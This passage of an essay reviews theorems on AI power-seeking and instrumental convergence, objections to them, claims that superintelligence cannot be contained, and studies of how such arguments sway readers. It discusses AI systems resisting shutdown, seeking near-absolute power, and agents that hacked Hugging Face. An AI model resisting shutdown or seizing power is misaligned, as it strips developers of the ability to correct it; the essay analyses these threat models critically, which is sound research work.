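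This objection seems correct, but a system that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem even if it did not seek power in other ways, because developers may need to switch it off to correct their mistakes.

Thorstad's next objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the household robot had nine dream states instead of one off state, it would have twelve possible final states, and three-quarters of all reward assignments would favour dreaming. Anyone who took the original count as a forecast should then expect most robots to choose Dreamland, and conclude that the danger is easy to fix.

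A more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and counting goats, and would value all nine states about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If nine dream states can count as one, the kitchen, the garden and the garage might too. To know how many states to count, we need to know which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

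The last objection is that shuffled goals may have nothing to do with what an agent does or could easily have done. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, but that doesn't mean they only narrowly avoided becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most shufflings give a crime the highest value. The person is no more likely to commit one, because the number of available crimes played no part in forming their character.

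Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad follows Gallow in thinking that arguments about power-seeking prove little because they assume little about AI systems, though researchers have often presented this as a strength. A stronger argument would have to include assumptions about how a system works, what it can learn and what its training environment is like. It would also have to define power in a sense that matters for catastrophe. In Turner and colleagues' sense, even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

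Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also complained that theorists imagine systems clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't, which the paper called the "wise fool" problem. The 2026 version no longer lists this problem separately, but it similarly argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

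That is weak evidence, because a system can answer a moral question correctly and still act differently when pursuing a task. The AI agents that set out to hack Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. But Thorstad's objections to the theorems don't depend on AI systems being good. They show only that we can't use a count of goals to predict how good or bad the systems will be.

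### A more general defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the critics have overlooked something right about instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he replies to both Thorstad and Gallow with a more general set of theorems, which apply to any finite series of choices and any goals about final outcomes. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting them to.

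In this framework, an agent's power depends on the range of lotteries, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, that it can choose from. Tarsney considers an agent with random goals, which favour no outcome in advance and rule out no pattern of preferences. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and would even accept some small risk to reach it. Survival often fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually still do nothing.

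Real choices are seldom this simple, since taking one path usually closes off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power could predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

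| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which position an agent will choose without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please. An easy-to-please agent prefers the power to prevent a disaster, while a hard-to-please one prefers the power to pursue its one ambition.

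Tarsney finds an important exception when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, but not at any risk. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent, but if they are worth 0.9, it should try only above 90 per cent. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of future AI systems if they have a good chance of taking control than if they face many rivals that can stop them.

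This is the best reply to Thorstad's complaint that the theorems don't address extreme degrees of power. Tarsney also observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit requires a wide range of agents to be *likely* to go to extremes, but a much weaker claim could justify precautions.

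But Tarsney's theorems still concern agents with random goals, and Tarsney says the paper gives no reason to think that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random. Those goals could be benign or include an aversion to power. Tarsney is also unsure how hard it will be to train AI systems reliably. And one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. The theorems support the claim that power would be useful for many goals, but they aren't enough to show that trained AI systems will try to take it from us.

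### Turner's second thoughts

Turner, the lead author of both *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and its sequel, now thinks that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about AI safety. In an online debate, a critic had argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so studying it tells us little about real systems. Turner at first defended it as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, but later added a note saying that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had made the work much less useful.

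Turner also regrets that the first paper treats a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. In modern training, reward mainly determines how strongly the training process adjusts the system after each action, and the system won't necessarily come to want reward or to pursue whatever earned it. In the 2024 essay, Turner regrets spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems because of this confusion, and jokes about being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

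Turner is still proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope, but prefers the sequel because retargetability might apply to realistic agents and training methods. Turner also thinks the theorems are informative about systems that make decisions based on preferences over outcomes.

As with Thornley on coherence, this criticism carries extra weight because Turner had every reason to defend the theorems. But the 2024 essay is mainly about whether language models would start scheming without being trained to pursue goals. It sets aside systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, and Turner still worries that people will build such systems and use them for large projects.

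## Does citing theorems change what lay readers think of AI risk?

No known experiment has compared an argument about AI risk with the same argument plus a theorem, so it is unknown whether citing the theorems about coherence or power-seeking makes lay readers more worried, less worried or neither. But researchers have tested other changes to such arguments, and one set of polls included a deliberately irrelevant argument.

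### An argument about music

In 2024, AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). The first estimates had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent.

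Ten of the eleven arguments were genuine. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents them as short lists of premises in plain words, without theorems. One is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI "species" with better abilities would dominate humans. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

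The music argument ranked third out of eleven for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates of the risk. Evidently, people can find an argument compelling without it changing their beliefs much. The rankings are shaky, though, because only about 45 people read each argument and every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3. "Compelling" is also ambiguous. Some participants may have been convinced, reasonably, that AI will make a lot of music, without thinking that this threatens anyone. Likewise, an irrelevant theorem could get a high rating just because it is true.

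The genuine arguments didn't change readers' estimates much either. In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. That is roughly 100 people against 75, and chance alone would produce a gap this big about six times in a hundred. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Adding one theorem to an argument will probably have an even smaller effect than the whole argument did.

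Small changes in the polls' design affected the results. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in eighty times. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An author who cites a theorem and lists its limits might therefore persuade fewer people than one who leaves them out.

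The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. The argument was that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5 per cent. One commenter suggested that participants had moved towards that figure. If so, the argument did badly because participants trusted the experts, since someone who started at 24 per cent would have lowered their estimate. A theorem contains no such figure, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of citing a theorem as an authority.

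### Wording, warnings and a real incident

Irrelevant mathematics changes how an argument looks without changing its substance. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled test of such a change in writing about AI. The researchers analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, either in wording that made the systems sound human ("how they think") or in more neutral wording ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording had little or no effect on most of the views they measured.

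Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the worry that the power-seeking theorems bear on most directly.

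Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. If so, an irrelevant theorem should change few minds, while a relevant one might change some. But the comparison was uneven because it set subtle changes in wording against unsubtle articles about danger. Readers would notice a theorem in the middle of a newspaper article much more easily than the difference between "behave in ways" and "exhibit patterns".

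Arguments can have more effect on people who choose to hear them. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then publicly put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

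There was no comparison group, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, it makes sense that newcomers would change their views most, since they have the least firm opinions. They are also least able to tell whether a theorem supports the conclusion.

The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives responded to scripts about AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Engagious reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect.

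Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, and its summary contains no figures. But the result is plausible. For listeners who can't check a theorem, it is more like Altman's warning than like the hack, because both the theorem and the warning require them to trust somebody's judgment about the future.

The subject of a message may matter more than whether it cites theorems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst, and the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic. This method only compares messages with each other, so a message about extinction could come last even if it worried everyone who read it.

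### Formal papers as credentials

Some people who work on AI risk think formal papers help to persuade researchers. One commenter told Turner that they often referred people at DeepMind to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* when explaining why AI systems might seek power. The commenter thought a formal paper from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's informal *The Basic AI Drives*.

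The comment is good evidence of how supporters have used the theorems, but not of how many researchers the theorems convinced. Reinforcement learning researchers also have better reasons than lay readers to prefer the formal paper, because they can check the proof and see which assumptions to dispute. Lay readers may learn only that a respected conference accepted the paper.

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred texts written for a machine learning audience. These tended to be more technical, less philosophical and by people in their own field. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had criticised mathiness with Lipton, got the highest ratings. Some respondents complained that other texts were speculative and asked for empirical evidence.

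"Technical" writing in machine learning often means experiments on real systems, so the results don't show that these researchers wanted more theorems. The texts also differed in author and content. Commenters on the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly argued for existential risk, so readers may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. One commenter proposed showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, which would have helped to separate the effect of the writing from that of the writer's status. Gates and Burns asked how much people liked and agreed with each text, not whether it had changed their minds.

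*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured opinions before and after reading. The survey was sent to 1,090 people, and 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students responded. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts: an excerpt on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an old essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk.

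Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but Field found no significant differences between the texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a standardised effect of about 0.85 or larger, which is above the usual threshold for a large effect. Measuring opinions beforehand makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but the study could still have missed a modest difference between the texts.

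Instrumental convergence is the main idea behind the power-seeking theorems. Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and the sample included some people who work in AI safety. The correlation is also weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

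### Impossibility theorems in the news

People also cite theorems for conclusions unrelated to coherence or power-seeking. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that we could never reliably stop a superintelligent machine from doing harm.

Their proof assumes that we have a perfect checker, which can always determine whether running a given program would harm people. We then write a program that runs another program, P, in isolation and harms people only if P finishes. We could use the checker on our program to find out whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

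The proof is short and convincing, but it doesn't rule out checking particular programs. Anyone can see that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. Developers need to check only the system they have built. They could also use an imperfect checker that blocks anything it can't prove safe. It would block many harmless programs, but it wouldn't let any harmful ones through.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligent machine would be useless if we restricted it that much. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering that does not follow from Turing's theorem. They also admit that people run billions of ordinary programs without any such guarantee, and that the theory of computation can't settle whether superintelligence would be safe in practice. Their mathematics is not enough to show that we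 could not control a superintelligent AI.

Much of the coverage left these qualifications out. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, attributed the conclusion to "theoretical calculations". ScienceAlert told readers that scientists had "crunched the numbers" on whether we could control such a machine and that the answer was "almost definitely not". The paper calculated no numbers, and a proof about all possible programs can't yield a probability for one of them. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) was more careful, reporting that the team had used calculations to "argue" for its view. The result also appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards, in the OECD's *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), where an AI-generated summary calls it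 a sign of "a credible future hazard".

In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt calls for a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI models. To support this, Hunt cites a paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as showing that there is "no solution" to the problem of controlling AI. Yet Hunt also reports that Yampolskiy thinks research might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

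Other researchers have cited a theorem to argue that there is no such machine to fear. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing power required grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. They imagined an engineer who has examples of how people behaved in various situations and wants a program that predicts human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argued that a method for finding such programs would also solve another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable.

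Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that the proof works only if the method has to learn almost any pattern, including ones designed to look random, such as the output of a secret code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. Guerzhoy pointed out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to recognise the objects in a well-known photograph collection, which neural networks had already done, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

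This is a strong objection, because a proof that would rule out something easy can't be a good reason to think something else is impossible. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. The theorem still shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern, but computer scientists had known that for decades. In the Dutch trade press, Computable (2024) reported the stronger claim that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning.

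Claims like this have persisted despite considerable progress in AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that artificial general intelligence is "mathematically impossible" because no model can capture systems as complex as the human mind. They attribute rising test scores partly to flawed tests and to test questions leaking into the training data. Neither can explain how AI systems have proved previously unproved theorems, although Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is more orderly than the open-ended situations they have in mind.

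No known study has measured what readers of these reports came to believe. But most lay readers probably encounter theorems about AI as these reports present them, in phrases such as "theoretical calculations" or "formally prove", with no symbols or list of assumptions. An experiment that showed people only equations would not test the effect of such phrases.

### More trust, less trust or no change?

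A theorem might make an argument about AI risk more persuasive by seeming to fill a gap in it. Many readers will wonder how we get from "the system has a goal" to "the system will fight us". If they learn that mathematicians have proved something about this, they may assume that the proof supplies the missing step, as readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments did with jargon. Some increase in belief would be reasonable, because a reader who had dismissed the subject as science fiction would learn from a relevant theorem that part of the argument is precise enough to prove.

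However, most people in the AI Impacts polls did not change their estimates even after reading a whole argument. They may see a theorem as a sign that the author is clever, and rate the text more highly, without becoming more worried about AI. Both sides can also cite theorems. Someone who reads that mathematics proves AI uncontrollable, and then that it proves human-like AI unattainable, may reasonably ignore both claims.

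A theorem could also reduce trust, because people tend to find difficult texts less credible. Some of Field's respondents reacted badly to formal-looking forecasts. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market. These respondents were experts criticising forecasts, but a lay reader might also doubt that anyone could be as certain about an unprecedented event as a proof implies. Someone who believed the headline about uncontrollable machines, and later learned that the proof concerned all possible programs, might become suspicious of better arguments too.

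Citing theorems seems most likely to raise lay readers' ratings of an argument's quality slightly, and to change their beliefs about AI risk too little for a poll of a few hundred people to detect. This is only a guess, because it relies on studies of jargon, charts and wording rather than theorems.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of citing theorems by giving different people the same short argument with different endings. Half would read an argument that AI systems will resist being switched off, and half an argument that machines that learn from examples will never match people. They would need the second argument because a theorem might have more effect when it supports a conclusion that readers already find plausible.

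| Version | Added to the risk argument | Added to the sceptical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Nothing |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Engineers have also found that every eutectic solder melts at a single temperature." | The same |
| Irrelevant theorem | "Mathematicians have also proved that every compact Hausdorff space is normal." | The same |
| Relevant theorem | "Mathematicians have also proved that, in a simple model, most possible goals favour staying switched on." | "Mathematicians have also proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern from examples." |
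| Relevant theorem with limits | The same, plus "The proof does not show which goals real systems will have." | The same, plus "The proof does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn." |

The sentence about solder, a metal used to join electronic parts, is true, technical and irrelevant. So is the theorem about Hausdorff spaces, which comes from the study of abstract shapes. Comparing the plain version with the solder version would show the effect of adding a technical sentence. Comparing the solder version with the Hausdorff version would show whether mathematics has any further effect, which Eriksson's experiment could not test. If the relevant theorem had no more effect than the Hausdorff theorem, readers would be responding to the mention of a proof rather than to what it proves.

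The last comparison would show whether an author loses any support by admitting a theorem's limits. Since the version admitting the limits is one sentence longer, some readers of the relevant theorem should get a neutral extra sentence instead. *Just the Facts* (2026) used this approach to study conversations in which an AI system argues people out of conspiracy theories. It removed one ingredient at a time from the conversations and gave a control group a conversation about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs.

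The experiment should use several theorems of each kind, because readers might respond to something peculiar about any single one. Some should be stated in words and others in symbols. No version should name a famous author or university unless the others do too.

Each participant would read one version, rate the argument's quality from 0 to 100, and estimate how likely the conclusion is. The researchers could then ask those who had read about goals whether the proof shows that real AI systems will resist being switched off. Anyone who says yes has misunderstood the proof. This question matters because a relevant theorem should sometimes change people's minds, and a rise in belief is much less worrying among readers who know what the theorem does not prove than among those who think it proves the conclusion.

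The number of readers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If each group has *n* readers, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The usual test calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a four-in-five chance of passing that test, the true effect must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. For a standardised effect of 0.2, this gives

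0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 392

Each group therefore needs about 390 readers, and ten groups need about 3,900. Detecting an effect of only 0.1 would take four times as many readers per group, as would testing whether a theorem adds 0.1 more to belief in one version than in another. Testing whether a theorem's effect differs by 0.2 between the risk and sceptical arguments would take about 780 readers per group, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

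Asking people for an estimate before they read as well as after would reduce the number of readers needed. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut the number needed for the belief measure by about half. But people who have just typed "10 per cent" may stick to it to look consistent. One solution is to ask for the first estimate a week earlier, among questions on other subjects.

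An experiment with 3,900 participants is quite feasible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied how people respond to doomsday predictions about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments had more than 10,000 participants, according to DIZH, a digital initiative of Zurich's universities. Paying 3,900 people for ten minutes each at $16.50 an hour, the rate Hou and colleagues planned for, would cost about $11,000 before the recruitment platform's fees.
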